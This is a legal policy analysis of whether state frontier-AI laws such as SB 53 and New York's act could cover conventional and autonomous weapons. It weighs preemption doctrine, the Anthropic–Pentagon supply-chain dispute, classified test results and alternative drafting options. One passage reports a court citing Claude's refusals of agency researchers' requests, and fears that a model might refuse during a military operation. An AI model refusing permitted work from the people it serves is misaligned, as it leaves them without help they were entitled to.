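Courts sometimes strike down state laws for interfering with foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business with Burma when they bid for state contracts. Congress had passed its own sanctions, which the President could tighten or relax. The Court held unanimously that federal law preempted the Massachusetts law because the state law reduced the President's bargaining power. No comparable federal statute lets the President manage what AI developers disclose about explosives.

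*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is more worrying for a drafter because it involved a California disclosure law. The state required insurers to disclose policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. The President had made agreements with European governments that favoured settling such claims through a voluntary commission. The Court held by five votes to four that California's law interfered with the President's foreign policy, although the agreements didn't mention preemption.

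A state disclosure requirement can therefore conflict with foreign policy even when no federal statute forbids it. But such a conflict requires an actual foreign policy, and the administration's general dislike of state AI laws is domestic policy. The case would matter more if the President reached an agreement with other governments on what developers should disclose about autonomous weapons.

*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) goes furthest in limiting state laws that affect foreign relations. Oregon let people abroad inherit property only if their own country gave Americans similar rights and would let the heirs keep what they received. This led Oregon's judges to assess how well communist governments respected property rights. The Supreme Court struck the law down as applied to heirs in East Germany, even though the Justice Department had said the law did not unduly interfere with foreign relations.

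The Supreme Court has rarely relied on *Zschernig* since, but the Ninth Circuit used the same reasoning in 2012 to strike down a California law on insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide. In *Garamendi*, the Supreme Court suggested that *Zschernig*'s approach might be appropriate for a state law that takes a position on foreign policy without seriously addressing a traditional state responsibility. A clause about bombings in California addresses such a responsibility, but one that makes a state court decide whether an ally's air force obeyed the laws of war would be much harder to defend.

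### Arms exports

The Arms Export Control Act lets the President control exports of weapons and related technical data. Companies need federal permission to send controlled items abroad, and showing controlled data to a foreign national in the United States also counts as an export.

This system governs who may receive weapons and military know-how. A state law requiring developers to test whether a model can improve a home-made bomb neither allows nor forbids an export. Such a law would conflict with the federal rules if it made a developer publish controlled data or punished a sale that the federal government had licensed. The state acts let developers redact documents and don't ban sales, so a clause that only added weapons to the definition shouldn't create either conflict.

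States already regulate some weapons information. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute computer files for 3D-printing guns to people in the state who aren't licensed manufacturers. Federal export rules also cover some such files, so a state and the federal government can regulate the same information for different reasons.

### Federal operations and contractors

Under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or the people it deals with. *United States v. Washington* (2022) concerned the Hanford site, where the federal government once made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Washington State had made it easier for federal contract workers at the site, but not other workers, to claim compensation for illness. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law because it imposed costs on the federal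 government that other employers in the state didn't face.

A state that required extra assessments only from developers with military contracts would make the same mistake. SB 53 and its counterparts apply to every large frontier developer, regardless of its customers, and a new weapons clause should too.

Neutral state rules can apply to military suppliers. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court let the state require out-of-state suppliers to report the liquor they sold to military bases and to label the bottles. Four justices objected to the labels, which raised the price the military paid. A yearly report on whether a model helps people build bombs is more like the sales reports than the labels.

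A state goes too far when it controls how a contractor does the federal government's work. California banned private immigration detention centres, which federal authorities relied on heavily in the state. The full Ninth Circuit held in *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022) that the ban was probably unconstitutional because it would override a federal decision about how to detain people. By the same reasoning, a state couldn't forbid a developer from supplying a model for a lawful military weapon, but requiring the developer to publish a risk assessment would leave the Pentagon to decide whether to use the model.

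### The states' own power over weapons

States have long punished people who make bombs, carry illegal guns or commit murder, and they have prosecuted even the largest attacks themselves. After a federal court sentenced Terry Nichols to life in prison for his part in the Oklahoma City bombing, Oklahoma tried him again, and in 2004 a jury convicted him of 161 murders. New York created its own terrorism offences within a week of the September 2001 attacks. California's Penal Code has a separate set of crimes for weapons of mass destruction, including the nuclear and vehicle-borne weapons in the definition that a drafter might borrow.

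Supporters of state power can also cite *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute implementing the international treaty on chemical weapons.

The Supreme Court threw out Bond's conviction. Six justices held that courts should not read a federal statute as taking over the punishment of local crime unless Congress has clearly said so, and that it hadn't done so here. The other three thought the statute did cover Bond's conduct but exceeded Congress's power. The decision therefore supports the view that states don't lose authority over a crime just because it involves a weapon that treaties also cover.

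*Bond* offers less support than it first appears to for state laws on attacks above the harm threshold. The majority distinguished Bond's crime, which caused a minor thumb burn, from assassination, terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering, and observed that those crimes have not traditionally been left mainly to the states. All the attacks that a wider definition would cover are closer to those crimes than to Bond's. States can still prosecute such crimes, as Nichols's second trial shows. *Bond* also limits how broadly courts will read federal statutes, but it gives states no new power over AI developers. That power comes from states' general authority over safety and business, under which they already regulate dangerous products.

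### Attacks at home and an ally's strike abroad

Attacks with piloted drones, attacks on substations and attacks with a new kind of weapon fall within ordinary state power if they happen in the state or threaten its residents. Federal rules govern the reliability of the interstate grid, but a state can prosecute someone who blows up a transformer, and it can ask a developer whether its model would help someone do that. State power also extends to attacks with self-directed drones, which the present definitions already cover.

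A state frontier AI law needs to exclude lawful US military strikes. Otherwise, a developer might have to report to state officials on the dangers of a military operation, and the state would come close to supervising the armed forces. The exclusion for federal activity is therefore roughly what the Constitution would probably require anyway.

The allied strike is harder because the exclusion in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers only "lawful activity of the federal government". The illustrative named-weapons clause counts only unlawful attacks, so a state court might have to decide whether another country's officers chose their targets properly. The Supreme Court objected to state courts making similar judgments about foreign governments in *Zschernig*, an inheritance case.

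A legislature could exempt all foreign armies except those under a federal arms embargo. The federal government would then judge each country, but the developer's duties would change whenever the list of embargoed countries did. A simpler solution is to limit the new weapons clause to attacks in the United States. The clause would still cover a hostile army's attack on an American city, and the state would never have to judge an ally's war.

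This limit would weaken a state law less than it seems to. The test for whether a model can help make a bomb more powerful is the same wherever the bomb might go off. The main loss would be in incident reports, because a developer wouldn't have to tell the state about a bombing abroad that its model had contributed to.

### Companies that supply the military

How the state acts apply to a defence contractor's work can be unclear. Suppose an arms maker uses a frontier model to design a missile for the Pentagon. The arms maker owes no duties under the acts unless it trains frontier models itself, but the model's developer may still have to decide whether the work creates a catastrophic risk. A court might treat work under a federal contract as activity "of the federal government" or as the company's own. If the missile is for an ally, the court is much more likely to treat the work as the company's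 own.

SB 1047 had a separate exception for federal contracts. According to the California Legislature, the bill's main safety duties would not have applied to a product or service to the extent that those duties would "strictly conflict" with a contract between the developer and a federal body. The duties would still have applied to every use outside the contract, so a developer that sold a model to the army would have had to meet them for a public chatbot built on the same model.

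SB 53 keeps the exception for duties that "strictly conflict" with a federal contract, but the exception would rarely apply to weapons. A contract to supply a targeting model doesn't normally forbid the developer from assessing whether the model helps terrorists, so the developer can meet both obligations. The contract must also be with a frontier developer. If the developer sells its model to an arms maker, and only the arms maker has a federal contract, the exception doesn't clearly apply.

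If the exception is easy to trigger, a developer and a federal agency could agree to keep all weapons tests secret, and the secrecy clause would then override the state's disclosure duty. An exception for weapons should therefore protect specific federal work and specific secrets, and leave the developer's other duties in place.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how a state duty might conflict with military purchasing, though it arose from the company's own terms and involved no state law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to supply AI to the Pentagon. Its terms for that work forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were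 only contractual, as Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI services contract. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

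The courts have split over the designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and misused the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation two to one. That designation rests on a supply chain security act that defines risk more broadly, to include manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

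On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). No decision on the request was known by early December.

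A state law could produce a similar clash through the developer's own framework. Suppose a company responds to a new autonomous-weapons clause by promising not to supply its model for such weapons until tests show that it can tell soldiers from civilians. If the Pentagon insists on being able to use the model for any lawful purpose, the company must rewrite its promise, break it and risk a state penalty, or lose the contract. It can rewrite the promise fairly easily, since the acts only require it to publish and justify the change. If it signed the contract without rewriting the promise, California's contract exception might excuse it, but New York's act has no such exception.

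The test results could also hurt a supplier. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation partly because Claude had refused requests from researchers at one agency, and because Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a model might refuse during an operation and that this could lead to deaths. A public report that a model often refuses weapons tasks, or performs them badly, would be similar evidence. Companies that want military contracts would therefore have a reason to test less or to describe their results vaguely.

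According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), the ruling could turn a law traditionally used against hostile or compromised suppliers into one used against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. If the ruling stands, a developer might worry more about how the Pentagon will react to its framework than about a $1 million state penalty.

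The dispute is still poor evidence that states lack the power to require assessments. The Pentagon objected to limits on what it could do with Claude, and SB 53 sets no such limits. The Pentagon also has its own reasons to want to know when a weapon might fail. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from some lawsuits under state law over faulty designs, but only if they had warned the government of any dangers that they knew about and it did not. A state duty to look for such dangers is compatible with that rule.

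However, courts would probably be receptive if a developer challenging a state clause made a concrete claim of military harm. When the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the designation in April 2026, it was reluctant to manage "how, and through whom," the Pentagon obtains AI during a conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. A state would have a stronger case if its clause plainly did not affect those choices.

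### Classified and export-controlled results

Some tests of a model's ability to help with weapons produce results that a developer can't lawfully publish. A test in a secure government facility may use classified designs, and a detailed record of how a model improved a missile's guidance could be controlled technical data.

The redaction rule in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) deals with most of this problem for published documents. A developer may remove what it must to protect national security or comply with federal law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. California's rule is similar. A developer could therefore report that it tested its model on explosives and found a serious capability without revealing the design it used.

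New York's redaction rule covers only documents that a developer publishes under the transparency section. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use go to a state office in confidence, and the act gives no express right to redact them. Confidentiality doesn't solve the problem, because federal law restricts who may see classified information, even among people who promise to keep it secret. The office may also pass the reports to other government bodies.

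New York lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the office has approved, but the developer must send the state a copy of each federal report when it files it. If the federal report is classified, the developer can't send the copy. Federal law would prevail, but a company facing a 72-hour deadline shouldn't have to work out for itself which law to follow.

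SB 1047 would have created more difficulties. It would have let developers redact confidential information from published safety protocols but given the Attorney General the unredacted versions on request. It would also have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Such records are good scientific practice, but those from a test of bomb-making could amount to instructions for making a bomb. A new testing duty should let developers store such details securely and give the state only the conclusions.

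Export-controlled data needs separate treatment because it is often unclassified. A developer might give it to an Illinois auditor without noticing that one of the auditor's staff is a foreign national, and so export it without a licence. The developer could avoid this by checking who will read the material or by removing the controlled parts, but the act should make clear that developers may remove them.

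### A wider exception

The following wording would handle the contractor, the ally and the secret results. It is an illustration and does not come from any bill.

> (a) "Catastrophic risk" excludes a risk from lawful activity by the federal government, or by another person acting within the terms of a federal contract, licence or other written federal authorisation.
>
> (b) The paragraph on conventional and autonomous weapons applies only to attacks within the United States.
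>
> (c) A developer may withhold from any document or report information that federal law forbids it to disclose to the recipient. As far as federal law allows, it shall tell the state that it has withheld information and why.
>
> (d) Paragraph (a) does not excuse a developer from assessing any other use of the same model.

| Case | Main federal objection | Present exclusion for federal activity | Wider exception |
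|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic attacks with drones, explosives or a new weapon | None of much weight | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Lawful US strike | The state would be supervising the military | Applies | Applies |
| Allied strike abroad | A state court would be judging a foreign army | Does not apply | Attack outside the clause |
| Company designs a missile for the Pentagon | Interference with military purchasing | Unclear | Applies within the contract's terms |
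| Company designs a missile for an ally | Conflict with a federal export licence | Probably does not apply | Applies if the work is federally licensed |

Paragraph (a) doesn't protect everyone who holds a federal licence. If a licensed explosives maker used a model to plan a bombing, the plan would be neither lawful nor within the licence. If thieves stole the maker's products and used a model to turn them into a bomb, the developer would still have to consider the risk, because it would come from the thieves rather than the maker.

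Paragraph (a) would, however, also widen the exclusion for CBRN weapons. A private laboratory that studies nerve agents under a federal contract would be exempt as long as it complied with the contract. A legislature that didn't want to change how the law treats CBRN weapons could limit paragraph (a) to the new weapons.

A state could also avoid much of the dispute with the Pentagon by naming explosives, where the public evidence of uplift is better, and leaving out autonomous weapons. The law would then not cover someone using a model to write targeting software for a drone armed with a gun, but developers would have no new duty to publish assessments of the weapons that Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about.

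## Comparing the amendments with other ways to close the gap

Both amendments add a route to the list, one by naming weapons and the other by describing the kind of attack that counts. A legislature could instead extend the existing route on crime, let an agency update the list, make developers look for unlisted dangers, gather evidence before deciding, or keep the present law. Extending the crime route would close most of the gap without defining any weapon. The remaining options make more sense for a legislator who isn't yet sure what belongs on the list.

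### Extending the crime route

The present crime route applies only when a model acts unsupervised, but most of the gap consists of cases where people commit much the same crimes with a model's expert help. A drafter could cover these cases with the following wording, which is illustrative and not taken from any bill.

> Providing expert-level assistance to a person in committing any of the following in the United States, by means other than a cyberattack: murder, attempted murder, assault that causes serious injury, or the intentional and unlawful destruction of property.

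The piloted drones would count whether they carried grenades or guns, because the pilot commits murder either way. The substation attack would count even if the group used only rifles. The new weapon injures 80 people and kills nobody, so the clause has to mention assault and attempted murder as well as murder. Lawful military strikes would still not count, as under the present crime route.

The clause would also cover someone who uses a frontier model to write targeting software for a murder. It would not cover an unsupervised model that blows up empty substations, since no person commits that crime. To cover that case, the drafter would have to add property destruction to the four crimes in the existing route.

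State criminal codes already define these crimes, so developers would face fewer new terms than under either amendment. The clause would not go out of date when someone invents a new weapon. It doesn't name firearms or weapons of war, which helps answer the free-speech and defence objections. Unlike the anchored comparable-severity clause, it doesn't require developers to estimate how hard an attack would have been without AI.

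The main drawback is that the clause would cover more methods of attack than a list of explosives and autonomous weapons. The harm threshold excludes ordinary murders, and the words "expert-level" exclude most help with rifles, but a developer would still have to consider expert help with committing mass murder by derailing a train, burning down a crowded hall or sabotaging a dam.

The clause overlaps with the CBRN route too, because a nerve agent attack on a crowd is murder. A legislature should still keep the CBRN route, because it gives developers a starting point for testing and doesn't depend on anyone's criminal intent.

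The drafter also has to decide whether the clause covers help that looked innocent when the model gave it. Without a limit, it could cover the film-maker's drone-tracking code if a murderer later used it. SB 1047 and New York's 2025 act referred to the law on aiding and abetting, under which a human helper generally has to know about the crime. That test would exclude the film-maker's request, but an attacker could get around it by telling the model he was writing a thriller. A compromise would cover help if the conversation would have made a competent expert suspect an attack. This would be less precise than the rest of the clause, but fairer to developers.

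### Letting an agency update the list

California already has a yearly process for updating parts of SB 53, but it doesn't extend to the routes. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend any needed changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. These definitions determine which companies and models the act covers, not which dangers.

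The department can only advise the legislature, so it cannot add a weapon to the law itself. Earlier drafts gave the Attorney General rulemaking power, but lawmakers removed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Restoring that power would not let the Attorney General add a weapon either, because it concerned only which developers the bill covered.

The legislature could add "catastrophic risk" to the department's list with a one-line amendment. But the section also directs the department to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as the act's purposes allow. If Congress passed a definition like the one in the FRONTIER Act, the department would have a reason to recommend covering cyber weapons and leaving out conventional ones. To get an independent view, the legislature would need to exempt the new task from that instruction.

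New York's office has a broader advisory role. From 1 January 2028, its yearly report must include any "recommended updates to this article", according to the New York State Senate. These recommendations aren't limited to particular definitions, so the office could propose covering conventional weapons. The report goes to the governor, the leaders of both houses and the relevant committees, but the legislature would have to pass a bill to make any change.

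The office can also adopt regulations under Section 1429 "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", but this power almost certainly doesn't include adding a route, because the statute lists the routes and says that the model must do "any of the following". The office could explain what "expert-level" means, but adding explosives would change the statute rather than implement it.

New York's courts have stopped agencies with much wider powers from making policy. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down indoor smoking rules that a health council had issued under its general authority over public health. The court objected that the council had balanced health against economic interests without guidance from the legislature, which had repeatedly failed to agree on the subject. It also found that the rules had not required special expertise in public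 health. An office inside the Department of Financial Services would have difficulty showing special expertise in explosives.

A more promising argument relies on the next sentence of section 1429, under which the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" for information that would help safety and transparency. The sentence doesn't mention catastrophic risk, and one of its examples is information gathered after a safety incident. The office might therefore be able to require developers to report their tests on explosives without a change to the definition.

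Developers would answer that permission to "consider" a requirement doesn't include permission to impose it, and that the act's purpose is to manage catastrophic risk. I think the office would have a reasonable case for a modest reporting rule, since a power only to consider requirements would be pointless. The Attorney General can seek penalties when a large developer fails to transmit a "compliant document" required under the article, which arguably includes a document that a rule requires.

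A legislature could avoid the dispute by expressly allowing an agency to add routes. The law should keep the harm threshold fixed, require published evidence of uplift and give legislators time to reject a new entry. Developers would still have a definite list, but a new administration could remove routes as easily as its predecessor added them.

### Bills that would change the state laws

New York's S10456 would require developers to do more about the dangers already on the list. As printed (New York State Senate, 2026), the bill would require regulations by 1 July 2028 that set minimum standards for frontier AI frameworks "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would review the standards every year for gaps and changes in the science.

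Those gaps are in the regulations. The bill keeps the existing definition, so the office couldn't use it to make frameworks cover armed drones. It would, however, make any later amendment more consequential. New York already requires a large developer to describe in detail how it handles each danger, but sets no minimum standard for the safeguards themselves. Under S10456, a new route added by amendment would be subject to whatever minimum standards the office had set.

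The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) was in the Internet and Technology Committee in mid-2026. If it doesn't pass by the end of the 2025–2026 session, its sponsor will have to reintroduce it. A related Senate proposal, *S. 10373*, deals with the outside verifiers who would check whether developers follow their frameworks.

No known bill in another state adds conventional weapons or an open-ended category to the routes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 among bills that share the core priorities of the three enacted laws. Michigan's bill uses a different threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously harmed, or more than $100 million in damage, according to *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and 'critical harm' measures in Lansing* (2025). The lower damage figure would matter for attacks on substations only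 if one of the bill's routes covered them.

Illinois legislators considered other versions before and alongside SB 315. One of them, SB 3261, has the same threshold and CBRN wording. Another, *HB4705*, covers both frontier AI and child protection and gives the Attorney General rulemaking power. A state that added conventional weapons would therefore be the first to do so.

### Making developers search for other risks

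The European Union doesn't rely on a closed list. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice offers one way to meet them. The code is voluntary, but the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here.

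Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how a company must look for "systemic" risks:

1. It compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on past incidents, near misses, facts about similar models and information from regulators.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.
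3. It adds four specified risks, whatever its own analysis found: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
4. It writes scenarios for each risk, then estimates the risk with tests, modelling and other evidence.
5. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

The company must complete this process at least once before it puts a model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the code to improve AI safety meaningfully if enough companies adopt it.

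Conventional weapons are not one of the four specified risks, but a company can't ignore them. The code's appendix, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives risks to critical infrastructure as an example for the first step. Its list of risk sources includes CBRN capabilities "and other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities", as well as the ability to control physical systems. "Other such" might mean only weapons as destructive as CBRN weapons, but the list is expressly non-exhaustive.

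A company could still discard the risk at the second step, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Advice that an old chatbot could give would fail the first condition. A company might also argue that one bombing, however deadly, doesn't spread at scale, though a regulator could reply that thousands of users have access to the same help. The substation attack has the best chance of qualifying because the list of examples includes infrastructure. It is harder to predict whether the piloted drones would qualify.

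A state could keep SB 53's numerical threshold and borrow the EU code's search for other risks. The framework would have to describe how the developer looks for other ways its model could contribute to an unlawful attack above the threshold, and what it found. The large companies that signed the EU code already do most of this work, but they report it to the EU's AI Office, so a state wouldn't automatically learn the results.

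The approach deals well with dangers that nobody has tested. The code recognises the precautionary principle where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment, while SB 53 applies only to "foreseeable and material" risks. The code is also flexible, because it lets companies match the depth of their work to the risk.

That flexibility makes compliance hard to check. Two developers could examine the same drone attack and reach opposite conclusions, and a state official would need considerable expertise to tell which had done a poor job. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and wanted regular guidance for companies. New York can charge large developers for the running costs of its office, which makes such a system more realistic there than in a state that relies on general taxation.

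Publishing the results would also raise the same free-speech problem as an open-ended clause. A state could reduce that problem by requiring a confidential summary instead, as it already does for risks from internal use.

### Asking for reports or a study first

A legislature that finds the evidence too limited to justify changing the risk assessments could instead require developers to report actual attacks. A developer would have to tell the state when it learned that its model had given material help in a violent attack, whatever the weapon. These reports would cover past events and require no predictions.

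The trigger for reporting would have to be much lower than the present threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. No attack linked to chatbots so far has met that threshold, so it would have produced no reports about them. Loss of control is already reportable if it causes any bodily injury. A similar trigger for attacks, such as one death or serious injury to a victim, would produce useful information much sooner.

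Governor Newsom's working group recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users because this "maximally grows the evidence base" (quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection). The same reasoning applies to conventional attacks. But a report can show what a model told an attacker without showing whether the attacker needed the model's help. A duty to report might also encourage companies to read more private conversations, so it should begin when a developer learns of an attack and should not require developers to monitor every user.

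The state could answer the question about uplift more directly by paying researchers to run the controlled comparison missing from the public evidence. The researchers should test explosives, armed drones, attacks on the grid and weapon design separately, because the uplift probably differs among them. They should also test a version of the model with its safeguards removed, which would need the developer's cooperation. Otherwise, a finding of little uplift might reflect only the model's refusals at the time of the test.

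Such a study would have to rely on experts' judgment of whether a plan would work, because nobody would build the bombs to check. Its results would also become outdated quickly as new models came out, so the legislature could order a repeat whenever models improve substantially. To stop the study from becoming an excuse for delay, the legislature could also set a deadline and state beforehand what result would justify an amendment.

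### Leaving the law alone

New York's and Illinois's duties haven't started, so legislators could reasonably wait to see whether companies take the current list seriously before extending it. Waiting would also keep the three definitions nearly identical. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

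Bombers and murderers can already be prosecuted, with or without a frontier AI law. Developers can voluntarily test whether their models help with explosives, and those that follow the EU code have some reason to. But a state would have no right to see the results, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk wouldn't cover a developer's misleading public statements about such help.

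Waiting does little harm if models give people little help with conventional attacks, but if they already help a lot, the state may learn this only after an attack and have no earlier tests to show what the developer knew.

### The options side by side

The table assumes that the model gave expert help that wasn't available elsewhere, and that the attack would have been much harder without it. It also assumes that every new duty keeps the existing exclusions and covers only unlawful attacks in the United States. "Yes" means the developer must treat the prospect of the attack as a catastrophic risk.

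| Option | 1. Piloted drones | 2. Self-directed drones | 3. Substations | 4. New weapon | 5. US strike | 6. Allied strike | Clarity | Added legal exposure | Added cost to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named-weapons clause | Yes, with explosives | Yes | Yes, with explosives | Some designs | No | No | High | Low, unless it names firearms | Moderate |
| SB 1047 clause, copied | Depends on the reading | Yes | Depends on the reading | Depends on the reading | No | No | Low | High | Hard to predict |
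| Anchored comparable-severity clause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Medium | Medium | Moderate to high |
| **Extended crime route** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Fairly high | Low to medium | Moderate to high |
| Agency power to add routes | If the agency adds it | Yes | If the agency adds it | If the agency adds it | No | No | High once a rule exists | Medium | Depends on the rule |
| Search for other risks | Must consider it | Yes | Must consider it | Must consider it | No | No | Low | Medium, if published | Low for EU signatories |
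| Reporting duty only | Report afterwards | Yes | Report afterwards, if it covers property | Report afterwards | No | No | High | Low | Low |
| Study first | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Unchanged | Very low | Low |
| Leave the law alone | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Unchanged | None | None |

### What would lead a legislator to each option

The choice depends largely on how a legislator reads the present evidence. Someone persuaded by GAO's attack plans and the Boko Haram interviews has enough reason to require disclosure now. Someone who wants proof of uplift before adding any duty should prefer a study, though a reporting duty would also help if they accept a small burden on companies. A study finding that models gave no advantage over a search engine would be a good reason to leave the law unchanged, at least until models improved.

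For legislators ready to add a route, the choice is mainly between predictability and coverage. The named-weapons clause suits a legislator who wants companies to know exactly what to test and worries mostly about explosives. The extended crime route suits one who thinks a death from a derailed train matters as much as a death from a bomb. The anchored clause suits one who wants to cover many kinds of attack, but only where AI makes a real difference, and will accept more argument about what counts.

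The choice also depends on which institutions a legislator trusts. A legislator who expects the dangers to change faster than the legislature can act might let an agency change the list, provided the agency can hire people who understand weapons. The EU approach requires more trust in companies, because they decide which unlisted risks deserve attention. It would appeal to someone who believes that developers know their models best and that a well-staffed regulator will challenge weak answers.

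Some people who accept that models help bombers still have good reasons to do nothing. They may think that time spent on explosives would be better spent on pathogens, or that one state's amendment would weaken the case for a national standard.
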